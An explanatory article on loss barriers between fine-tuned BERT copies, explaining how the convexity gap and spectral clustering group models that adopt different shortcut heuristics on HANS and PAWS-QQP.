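# Loss barriers between fine-tuned language models and the shortcuts the models learn

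## Fine-tuning, shortcuts and loss barriers

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large body of general data and trains it a little further on examples of one task. This takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it many times from the same starting point. The resulting copies usually score about the same on the task's standard test, but they can differ a great deal on other inputs. For example, one may follow a sound rule while another follows a shortcut that happens to give the right answer on ordinary examples. Researchers can compare two copies by gradually blending the weights of one (the numbers that training adjusts) into the weights of the other. If the blended models predict worse than the two originals, there is a loss barrier between the copies. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, reported that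 barriers between copies of a language model tend to separate copies that rely on different shortcuts. If that were true in general, a researcher could learn something about a model's rule without first guessing which unusual inputs would expose it.

Most of this work uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network trains on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia through two exercises. In one, the training program picks 15% of the words or word pieces at random and blanks out most of them, and the network predicts the originals. In the other, the network is given two sentences and predicts whether the second followed the first in the text. Neither exercise needs human labels. After pretraining, the 110 million weights of the smaller version of BERT encode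 a good deal about English and nothing about any specific task.

The second stage is fine-tuning. An engineer adds one new layer on top, the classifier head, which turns BERT's summary of the input (a list of 768 numbers) into a score for each possible answer. For a task with three answers, the head has 768 × 3, or 2,304, weights, which start at random values because they weren't part of pretraining. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights, old and new, over a few passes through the data. Devlin and colleagues report that this takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

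In this recipe, the starting values of the head and the order of the training examples are random. A random-number generator supplies both, and a single number, the seed, determines its output. Fine-tuning again with a different seed and everything else unchanged produces another copy of the model. Devlin and colleagues found that their larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran several random restarts and kept the best one.

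### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

The differences between copies appeared in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Juneja and colleagues use the premise "The dog scared the cat", which entails the hypothesis "The cat was scared by the dog" because the hypothesis is the premise in the passive. The premise doesn't entail "The dog was scared by the cat". All three sentences share the words "dog", "cat" and "scared", so only the grammar distinguishes the true pair from the false one.

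Models usually learn the task from MNLI, a dataset introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). To build it, 387 paid annotators read lines from existing texts and wrote three new sentences for each line, one definitely correct given the line, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. These became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. The training set has 392,702 sentence pairs from five kinds of text, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. The standard test, called "matched", uses new pairs from the same five kinds, so it doesn't test models on styles of text that were missing from training.

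A test drawn from the same source as the training data can't expose a shortcut that works on both. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models use three shortcuts, and counted how many MNLI training pairs fit each one and how many contradict it.

| Heuristic | The rule | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs that fit | MNLI pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
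| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical part of it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

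The count in each row includes the counts in the rows below it, because a complete grammatical part of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise.

The overlap pairs make up about 0.6% of the training set, and the 261 that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.07%. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so training puts little pressure on it to correct them. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can handle those with a second shortcut about the word "not" while keeping the first, so the 261 are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than their number suggests.

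McCoy and colleagues built a diagnostic set, HANS, to test whether a model follows the shortcuts or reasons correctly. They wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. To reduce the chance that a model would fail for irrelevant reasons, they used only nouns that are plausible subjects or objects of the verbs around them, and only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical pattern that the pair needs. HANS has only two answers because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences, so a model's "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "not entailed".

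A model that answers "entailed" whenever the words overlap scores 50% on HANS, the same as random guessing. The words overlap in every HANS pair, so the model always answers "entailed". It scores 100% on the pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis and 0% on the rest, which averages to 50% over the two halves. Accuracy on the non-entailed half distinguishes the shortcut from guessing, because guessing would score 50% there, while a score near zero means the model consistently gives the wrong answer.

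McCoy and colleagues tested four models with quite different designs, including BERT. All four did well on MNLI and nearly perfectly on the entailed half of HANS, but in most cases they scored below 10% on the non-entailed half. BERT scored 0% on the simplest kind of pair, the subject-object swap ("The judge called the lawyer", so "The lawyer called the judge"). A low score does not prove that the heuristic is the cause, and the three rules overlap too much for HANS to show exactly which of them a failing model uses. But the models do not label everything "entailed" on MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, so their habit of doing so on HANS has something to do with shared words. BERT can also tell a subject from an object. Other researchers had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, and the failures became less severe when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like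 pairs to the training data. They attributed the failures mostly to the training data.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The discussion so far concerns one fine-tuned BERT model, but McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights and were trained for three epochs with the same code. They differed only in the initial values of the classifier head and the order of the training examples.

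The hundred copies performed nearly the same on the standard test, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 pairs in the set. All hundred labeled the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

On subject-object swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Across all the non-entailed overlap pairs (the part of HANS that later work calls HANS-LO), it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Every copy still got at least 93% of the entailed overlap pairs right, so the copies at the upper end had not become generally reluctant to answer "entailed". They distinguished some sentences by structure where other copies did not.

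The copies varied much less on the non-entailed pairs for the other two heuristics, scoring between 1% and 14% for subsequence and between 3% and 24% for constituent. Within the overlap pairs, no copy scored above 4% on passives, where, for example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". The better copies took word order into account for some constructions but still ignored it for others, so it would be too generous to say that they learned grammar.

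McCoy and colleagues offered an explanation that they did not test. Training searches for weights that give few errors, and there may be many equally good sets of weights where the search can end, with the seed deciding which one a given copy reaches. Testing this explanation requires a way to describe these sets of weights and what lies between them.

### Measuring what lies between two models

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over many examples. If that probability is 0.9 for one example, the loss on that example is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than hesitant ones. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but different losses.

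If a model had only two weights, it would be a point on a map, and its loss would be the altitude there. Weight space extends this map to one dimension per weight, 110 million for the smaller BERT. Each fine-tuned copy is a point in this space. Training moves the copies downhill, toward lower loss, and all hundred start from practically the same point.

Linear interpolation is the straight line between two of these points. If A and B stand for the full lists of weights of two models, the blend at position α, a number between 0 and 1, is

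αA + (1 − α)B,

worked out weight by weight. At α = 1 this is A, at α = 0 it is B, and at α = ½ every weight is the average of the two. Each blend is a complete model that one can run on a test set. It should not be confused with averaging the two models' answers, which is a much safer operation. A weight does its job only in combination with the others, and averaging two working combinations can easily yield one that does not work.

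The barrier height measures how badly the blending goes. In the form given by Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, which Juneja and colleagues adopted, it is

BH(A, B) = the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)],

where L is the loss. The first term is the loss of the blend. The bracket is what the loss would be if it simply changed in proportion from one end to the other. Suppose A has a loss of 0.40, B has 0.60, and the halfway blend has 0.75. The proportional value halfway is 0.50, so the excess there is 0.25, and if no other point on the line has a larger excess, 0.25 is the barrier height.

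An earlier definition compares the highest loss on the line with the unweighted average of the losses at the two ends. The two definitions agree when the ends have equal loss. When the ends differ, the older one can report a barrier even if the loss rises evenly from one end to the other. For example, if the loss climbs evenly from 0.40 to 0.60, the older definition gives 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, while the formula above gives zero. Researchers can't test every α, so they evaluate a series of blends or, in the case of Entezari and colleagues, only the halfway one, which came within 0.0001 of the true maximum in their experiments.

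Two trained models are linearly mode connected if there is practically no loss barrier on the straight line between them ("mode" is an older word for a low point of the loss). The straightness matters because earlier work on image classifiers found that curved paths of nearly constant loss join trained networks almost regardless of how the networks were trained, so we learn little about a particular pair by finding one. Straight paths of nearly constant loss are much less common.

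Juneja and colleagues define a basin as a region where blending any number of models, in any proportions, gives a loss that exceeds the correspondingly weighted average of their losses by no more than a set tolerance. Whether two models share a basin therefore depends on the tolerance and on the data used to compute the loss. The loss along the line between two models may be flat on MNLI pairs but not on HANS pairs.

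### Why a barrier need not mean a difference

Permutation symmetry, a property of neural networks that has nothing to do with language, is a reason for caution here. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so if two of them are swapped and their outgoing connections are swapped to match, the network computes exactly what it did before.

Two networks that behave identically can have a high loss barrier between them if their hidden neurons are in a different order. For example, a small network might have two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. In network A, the first neuron reads x and adds its result to the output, while the second reads y and subtracts its result. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so it gives the same output as A for every input. Halfway along the straight line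 between their weights, each neuron reads an equal mixture of x and y, and its outgoing weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0, so the network outputs zero for every input.

Large networks have a vast number of such rearrangements, about 10^55,109 for the standard image classifier ResNet-50, according to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). The year before, Entezari and colleagues had conjectured that rearrangement accounts for most of the barriers between separately trained networks, and that nearly all such networks would lie in a single basin if their neurons were suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues gave the conjecture its best support with algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match another's as closely as possible. These algorithms entirely removed the barrier between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

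They also constructed a counterexample, a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training would be unlikely to arrive at it. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the evidence shows only that for each pair of networks some reordering connects the two. It does not show that each network has one reordering that connects it to all the others at once, which a single shared basin would require.

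Fine-tuned copies inherit their neurons from the same pretrained model in the same order, and fine-tuning is short enough that it probably reorders them little. Juneja and colleagues ran the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues on their BERT copies and found the neurons within each attention head already lined up. They could not rule out a better reordering that the method missed, but differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the barriers they found.

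### The view from image classification before 2022

By 2022 researchers had a fairly settled picture of when the loss stays low along the straight line between two trained networks' weights. Almost all of the evidence came from image classifiers, and later results have complicated the picture.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different order of examples and different random alterations to the images. They then tested blends of the two finished copies' weights, and counted the pair as connected if the error along the line between them rose by less than two percentage points. When they made the copies at the very start of training, the blends in the middle were no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network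 they tried. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies that split later end up in the same basin simply because they have less time to drift apart. They gave the copies a full-length training run after the split, whenever it happened, and the results on CIFAR-10 did not change. The basin is settled early in training, and after that neither the order of the examples nor the random alterations to them affects it.

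Pretraining resembles a very long period of shared training, so one would expect fine-tuned copies of a pretrained network to be connected as well. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on several new kinds of image, including chest X-rays, photographs and quick sketches. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, and some blends of the two performed slightly better than either copy. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. Networks trained from scratch on the same images had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. Fine-tuned copies were closer together in weight space than networks trained from scratch, by a wide margin on photographs (193 against 815) but only a small one on chest X-rays (200 against 255).

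Together with the results on reordered neurons, this suggested that training finds essentially one basin, which pretraining determines in advance. Practical methods came to rely on this idea, especially averaging several fine-tuned models into one. Neyshabur and colleagues had limited their study to images and noted that transfer works differently in text. The averaging methods worked well on images but less well on text, an early sign that the idea might not hold for text.

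The hundred BERT copies suited this question because their weights were public and their behaviour on HANS was already known. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs along straight lines between the copies' weights. They found large barriers between some copies and negligible ones between others, and the copies fell into two clusters that differed in how they handled HANS.

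## How models are compared and sorted into clusters

Juneja and colleagues reduced each pair of the hundred copies to one number, collected the numbers in a table, and used the table to group the copies. They did not use HANS in the sorting, so the clusters' different behaviour on HANS is a finding and not built into the method.

### One number for each pair

For each pair of copies, the researchers drew a random sample of 512 examples from the standard MNLI test. They mixed the two copies' weights in steps of one tenth, which gave nine blends in addition to the two copies. They ran all eleven models on the same 512 examples, so a sample that happened to be hard would raise all eleven losses together and would not change the shape of the loss curve much.

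They could have taken the barrier height from these eleven losses. They used the convexity gap instead, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

CG(A, B) is the largest value of BH(γA + (1 − γ)B, βA + (1 − β)B) over all γ and β from 0 to 1.

The two models inside BH are blends of A and B at positions γ and β. When γ = 1 and β = 0, they are A and B, so the whole line from A to B is one of the stretches. The convexity gap is therefore never smaller than the barrier height.

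On a graph of the loss along the line between two models, any three points can be compared by drawing a straight segment between the outer two and measuring how far the middle point lies above it. The convexity gap is the largest such distance. Eleven measured losses give 165 ways to choose the three points. The barrier height uses only the nine in which the outer points are the two original models.

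The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose five models along a line have these losses:

| Position on the line | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Height above the straight line joining 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Height above the straight line joining 1/4 and 3/4 | | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | |

No blend has a higher loss than the two original models, so the barrier height between them is 0. On the middle half of the line, however, the loss climbs from 0.30 to 0.45 and comes back down, so that stretch has a barrier height of 0.15. No other stretch has a higher barrier. On the stretch from 0 to 3/4, for example, a straight line between the losses at the two ends passes through 0.37 at the midpoint between the models, and the actual loss there is only 0.08 higher. The convexity gap is therefore 0.15.

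By the usual definition, these two models are linearly mode connected, and their average has a slightly lower loss (0.45) than either model. But the loss along the line between them has two dips with a ridge in the middle. Moving along the line from each model for as long as the loss falls leads to a different dip. The models are therefore in separate basins, even though the barrier height is zero because both models have a higher loss than the ridge.

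Juneja and colleagues found a curve of this kind, in which the MNLI loss between two copies that did well on HANS-LO dropped well below the loss of the copies themselves. The ends of a line are a poor reference for judging the points between them when some of those points have lower loss. Juneja and colleagues also found that barrier height gave less distinct clusters than the convexity gap on the same copies.

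However, the example concerns only one straight line. Training can move in 110 million directions, so a ridge on that line does not prevent training from going around it.

### What counts as a basin

The two dips show how Juneja and colleagues' idea of a basin differs from that of Entezari and colleagues, who had in mind a largely stable region at the bottom of the loss surface. Juneja and colleagues cared instead about whether models could reach the same low-loss points along straight lines on which the loss does not rise. They conceded that training does not actually follow straight lines, but researchers often use such lines as a simplified picture of it.

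Their definition starts from a convex set of weight settings, which is a set that contains every blend of its members. Such a set is an ε-convex basin if, for any members w₁, …, wₙ and any proportions α₁, …, αₙ that are not negative and add up to 1,

L(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₙL(wₙ).

Here ε is the tolerance. A group of trained models forms an ε-convex basin if the set of all their blends meets this condition. When ε = 0, the loss over the region is a convex function, shaped like a bowl, and it never rises along a straight line from any point to the lowest point.

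Real loss surfaces are rarely perfectly bowl-shaped. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured the curvature of the loss while training several small networks, most of them image classifiers. At nearly every stage, the surface curved slightly downward in some directions. A small tolerance allows a region to count as bowl-shaped despite this slight downward curvature.

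The convexity gap is tied to this definition by a short proof. Suppose A and B both lie in an ε-convex basin.

1. The basin contains every blend of its members, so it contains any two points P and Q on the line between A and B.
2. Apply the condition to P and Q alone. For every α, the loss of αP + (1 − α)Q exceeds αL(P) + (1 − α)L(Q) by at most ε.
3. The largest such excess is, by definition, the barrier height between P and Q, so that barrier height is at most ε.
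4. This holds for every choice of P and Q on the line, and the convexity gap is the largest of these barrier heights. It is therefore at most ε too.

The result is useful for ruling out that two models share a basin. If the convexity gap between them is 0.15, as in the example, no basin with a tolerance below 0.15 contains them both, whatever the loss is elsewhere in weight space. We could not have concluded this from the barrier height, which is zero. A small gap does not prove that two models share a basin, because the result is proved in only one direction.

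### Why pairs are not enough

The definition covers blends of any number of models, while the convexity gap covers only blends of two. The difference matters as soon as there are three models. If models A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, the blends of each pair form an edge, and an equal mixture of all three is at the centre, which is not on any edge.

A loss can be flat on every edge and high in the middle. Suppose the loss is 0.40 + 13.5 × a × b × c, where a, b and c are the proportions of the three models. On any edge one of the proportions is zero, so the loss is 0.40 all along it and all three convexity gaps are zero. At the centre each proportion is 1/3, so the product is 1/27 and the loss is 0.90. A researcher who tested only pairs would find every pair perfectly connected, but would get a bad model from averaging all three.

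Juneja and colleagues checked for this by plotting the MNLI loss across planes, each passing through three fine-tuned copies. When the three included both copies that did well on HANS-LO and copies that did badly, a large central barrier spread outward and cut across the edge between the two kinds. When all three were of the same kind, the central barrier was smaller, and it was smallest for three copies that did well. Because some barrier remained even then, copies that comfortably pass the pairwise test form a basin only if the tolerance is large enough to cover that barrier.

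*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* points out that the loss is not necessarily convex in the region between trained networks, even when every pair of them is linearly connected. The lines joining the networks are made of blends, and a blend on one line may not be linearly connected to a blend on another. If the convexity gap were zero between every two points in the region, including blends, the loss would be convex there and any mixture of the networks would be safe. Researchers test only the lines between the trained networks, which are a tiny part of the region.

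Evidence about mixtures of more than three models comes from outside language. In work first done in 2022, Yunis trained small networks on image classification and on a regression task, split each run partway through into many copies (300 for one network), and mixed all the finished copies in random proportions. If the split came after an early phase of training, the mixtures almost always had a lower training loss than the finished copies nearest to them. Random changes to a finished copy's weights almost always raised its loss, so the low loss was specific to the region between the copies. This test is much broader than three-model planes. But because it compares mixtures with the finished copies at the corners, it is closer to a many-model version of barrier height than of the convexity gap, and it could miss ridges between dips inside the region. Planes alone can't establish whether the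 BERT clusters would pass even this test.

### From a table of gaps to two clusters

One hundred copies make 4,950 pairs. With nine blends per pair, that is 44,550 blends, which took 114 hours to build and run on graphics processors. The result is a table with a row and a column for each copy and the pair's convexity gap in each cell. Juneja and colleagues first drew the table as a coloured grid, with the copies ordered by their accuracy on HANS-LO, and blocks of small gaps were visible.

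The next step is to turn the blocks into groups. One way is to call two copies connected if the barrier between them is below a threshold, and to put connected copies together. This can group two copies that are not connected to each other. For example, if A and C lie at the two ends of an L-shaped valley and B lies at the corner, the straight lines from A to B and from B to C stay on the valley floor, but the line from A to C goes over the hill. A and C still end up in the same group because both are connected to B. For this reason, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* argues that it makes no sense to speak of networks "lying in the same mode" unless connection is transitive, which is not guaranteed.

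Juneja and colleagues chose spectral clustering, which uses all the gaps at once and needs no such threshold. It is a standard technique for data where the distances between items are known but the items have no useful coordinates. The copies do have coordinates, their weights, but the distance between weights is not the same as a gap in the loss.

In general, the technique converts distances into similarities, so that a small gap between two copies becomes a strong link and a large gap a weak one. It then gives each copy a few new coordinates, chosen so that strongly linked copies get nearly equal values. These coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, and the technique is named after the matrix's spectrum, which is its set of eigenvalues. Copies linked by many small gaps sit close together in the new space, called the spectral embedding. A simpler algorithm,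 k-means, can then divide the points into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and recomputing the centres.

This gives each copy a cluster, but Juneja and colleagues also wanted to know how firmly it belongs there. If w is the copy's position in the embedding and c₁ and c₂ are the centres of the two clusters, they computed

‖w − c₁‖ − ‖w − c₂‖,

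the distance to one centre minus the distance to the other. A copy at distance 0.2 from c₁ and 0.9 from c₂ scores −0.7 and belongs clearly to the first cluster. One at distances 0.5 and 0.6 scores −0.1 and is near the boundary, where the score is zero. It is this score that they compared with accuracy on HANS-LO.

An algorithm set to find two groups will return two even if the copies form a single cloud, so the split alone is not evidence of two basins. That evidence has to come from the table, where gaps should be clearly smaller within the groups than between them.

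### How much the measurement can miss

The comparisons and clusters are based on eleven losses per line, each averaged over 512 examples, which is fairly coarse. The experiments on reordered networks in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* used 25 positions per line and 10,000 examples. That is about twenty times as many examples, which cuts the random error of each loss by a factor of about 4.4. However, those experiments involved far fewer pairs, and measuring 4,950 lines at that resolution would take a lot of compute.

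Wide spacing between measurements can make the computed gap too small, because a ridge between positions 0.42 and 0.48, for example, would fall entirely between two measurements. Random error from a limited sample tends to make the gap too large, because the gap is the maximum of many comparisons and the largest is likely to be one that chance has raised. Even if the true loss curve were perfectly bowl-shaped, 165 noisy comparisons could easily produce a small positive gap. Small gaps are therefore hard to interpret, and a gap of zero is unlikely.

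Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI measurements with 256 examples to check the effect of sample size. Every copy stayed in the same cluster, although the correlation between the cluster score and HANS-LO accuracy became weaker (−0.65). The sorting therefore doesn't seem to depend on which examples were sampled. The check doesn't test whether the points along each line are spaced too widely to detect narrow ridges. However, a missed ridge on one line changes only one of the 99 gaps that determine a copy's position, so isolated misses would probably not move a copy to the other cluster. Ridges would have to be both narrow and common to do that.

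Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, reordered their neurons so that they matched in pairs, and measured accuracy along the lines between them. The "peaks" in the paper's title are narrow peaks in accuracy rather than ridges, and they occur near the ends of the line, where the blend is better than the original network. For the widest networks in the main experiment, mixing in a tenth of the partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, and accuracy then dropped toward the middle. The loss was also lower at the best blend, at 0.222 against about 0.235 for the original networks.

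Missing a dip also makes the convexity gap too small. The gap is measured from the lowest points on either side of a ridge, so if the grid misses the dips near both ends, the ridge looks lower than it is. In a smaller type of network, Kiss and colleagues found the useful blends between 0.3% and 1.5% of the way along the line, where a grid of tenths has no points. The error would be slight, however, because the dip in the loss was only about 0.013 in the case above.

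It is also uncertain whether fine-tuned language models have such dips. Without reordering, the gains in accuracy mostly disappeared, and BERT copies, whose neurons share an order from the start, fall between the two cases. If the dips do exist, they would add a little to gaps that are already there. A hidden ridge in the loss, however, could make two separated copies look connected, and only a finer grid on the BERT copies themselves could rule it out.

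## How the clusters behave on three language tasks

Juneja and colleagues sorted fine-tuned copies of BERT into clusters by the loss between them, then tested whether the clusters also behaved differently on inputs unlike the training data. They used 100 copies fine-tuned for natural language inference, 100 for recognising duplicate questions and 48 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The clusters differ a great deal on inference and only slightly on duplicate questions, while the finding on grammaticality depends on a single copy.

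### Natural language inference

Of the hundred inference copies, 88 fell into the larger cluster and 12 into the smaller. On HANS-LO, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%, with standard deviations of 11.0 and 3.3 points. The best copy in the smaller cluster scored about 16%, but a low score doesn't prove that a copy belongs to that cluster. If the larger cluster's scores roughly follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its copies also scored below 16%.

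On average, copies in the larger cluster scored 30%, which is below chance. They still answered "entailed" on seven out of ten pairs where that answer is wrong. McCoy and colleagues broke down the scores of all hundred copies by sentence type, and the table shows nine of the types. The correct answer is "not entailed" in every row.

| Part of HANS | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
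|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
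| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 2% | 17% | 42% |
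| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The average copy was right fairly often when the premise had an extra phrase or a second noun joined by "and", less often on plain swaps of subject and object, and almost never on passive sentences. A HANS-LO score of 30% combines these different accuracies.

Juneja and colleagues took the five copies with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the five with the lowest, and blended them in pairs, with ten pairs within each group and 25 across the two groups. The MNLI loss stayed low when both copies came from the same group, but rose to a barrier when they came from different groups. The blends on the barrier also had lower MNLI accuracy. Choosing the extremes makes the contrast look sharper than it would be between typical copies, so the clustering of all hundred copies is better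 evidence that there are two groups.

Juneja and colleagues also measured the HANS-LO loss of the same blends. Between two of the worst copies, the loss fell well below its value at either end. Between two of the best copies, it fell only slightly, although the MNLI loss fell more there than between the worst copies. They concluded that the basin of the bad copies contains models that generalise better than those produced by training.

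That conclusion is doubtful, because the accuracy of the blends did not consistently improve along with their loss. If a copy gives the correct answer to a pair a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6. A blend that gives it 0.30 has a loss of only 1.2, but it makes the same mistake, answering "entailed" with less confidence. Juneja and colleagues took the mismatch as a sign that the blends differ in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A lower loss halfway between two bad copies is therefore weak evidence that the blend follows a better rule.

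Along a curved path from a bad copy to a good one, the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the HANS-LO loss rose to a peak. On the straight lines between good and bad copies, the MNLI loss had a peak and the HANS-LO loss did not. So the MNLI loss of a blend is a poor guide to how the blend handles word overlap. The clusters are informative about the copies that training produces, but not about every point between them.

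### The reversal on constituent pairs

The smaller cluster did better than the larger one on the constituent pairs, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise but does not follow from it. Juneja and colleagues argue that this is because the larger cluster learned the constituent heuristic and the smaller one did not. A copy using this heuristic answers "entailed" when the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. Recognising complete clauses takes some grammar, so they call the larger cluster syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware.

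If this is right, the smaller cluster does better because it lacks the knowledge that the shortcut needs, not because it reasons better. Across the hundred copies, those that did well on the constituent pairs tended to do worse on MNLI and most of the other diagnostic sets, which fits this account.

The larger cluster does better on the overlap pairs and the smaller one on the constituent pairs, so the clusters must differ in more than how readily they answer "entailed". If that were the only difference, the more reluctant cluster would do better on every set of pairs where "entailed" is wrong.

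However, this account does not fully explain the results on the constituent pairs. A copy that answered "entailed" whenever the words overlapped would score 0% on those pairs too, so it could not do better than the larger cluster. When McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS, they similarly found that the BERT model they tested did better on constituent pairs than on subsequence pairs, although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. They suggested that a model can adopt a general rule but make exceptions for special cases, or that the sentences they chose for one set were harder.

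The copies in the smaller cluster may likewise follow the overlap rule with exceptions for sentences that contain words like "unless" or "said". But if the mere presence of "unless" triggered the exception, it would apply equally to both clauses of the sentence, and the table shows that it does not. All hundred copies got at least 14% of the pairs right when the hypothesis was the clause after "unless", and none got more than 3% right when it was the other clause. So even the twelve copies in the smaller cluster are somewhat sensitive to word order. They may be using position rather than grammar, for example by predicting non-entailment for whatever comes straight after "unless". Still, the name "syntax-unaware" describes a difference of degree between the clusters.

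The difference on constituent pairs is also small in absolute terms. Even the best copy scored no higher than 24% on them.

On the subsequence pairs, the copies with low scores tended to be in the smaller cluster, as on HANS-LO, but the pattern was much weaker. Juneja and colleagues used this to argue against the alternative explanation that the clusters differ in awareness of word position rather than grammar. The subsequence heuristic depends on which words are next to each other, so if the clusters differed in position awareness, a copy's cluster should be a good predictor of whether it uses that heuristic, and it is not.

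This argument is not very strong, because the subsequence scores leave little variation to predict. The standard deviation of the hundred scores was 2 points on the subsequence pairs, compared with 4 on the constituent pairs and 12 on HANS-LO. Juneja and colleagues also found that a copy's subsequence score rises with both its overlap score and its constituent score. Since the larger cluster does better on overlap pairs and the smaller one on constituent pairs, the two effects could partly cancel out on subsequence pairs and leave a weak pattern, whatever the clusters differ in.

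### Duplicate questions

The second task uses Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The model has to decide whether two questions are duplicates, meaning they ask the same thing. Shared words are a good clue here too. According to *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), about 1,000 of the pairs contain exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are duplicates.

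Zhang and colleagues built a diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, on which this clue fails. A program took a Quora question and swapped words or phrases of the same type, such as two adjectives or two place names. It used a language model to find the most natural result, and discarded the pair if the new sentence was much less natural than the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Human annotators then corrected or rejected bad sentences, and five of them judged whether each pair had the same meaning. The finished set contains only pairs on which at least four agreed, and 31.3% of these are duplicates.

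BERT fine-tuned on QQP alone got 90.5% of ordinary QQP pairs right but only 33.5% of PAWS-QQP pairs. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS-QQP pairs to the training data, accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose to 85.0% and accuracy on QQP did not change. So BERT can learn to use word order on this task, but it hardly does so when trained only on ordinary QQP pairs.

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies on QQP with the settings that Google recommends, and again found distinct clusters when they measured the loss on ordinary QQP pairs. They scored the copies on PAWS-QQP with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the proportion of the pairs the model calls duplicates that really are duplicates. Recall, R, is the proportion of the real duplicates that the model finds. Then

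F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The larger cluster had a mean F1 of 0.436 and the smaller one 0.424.

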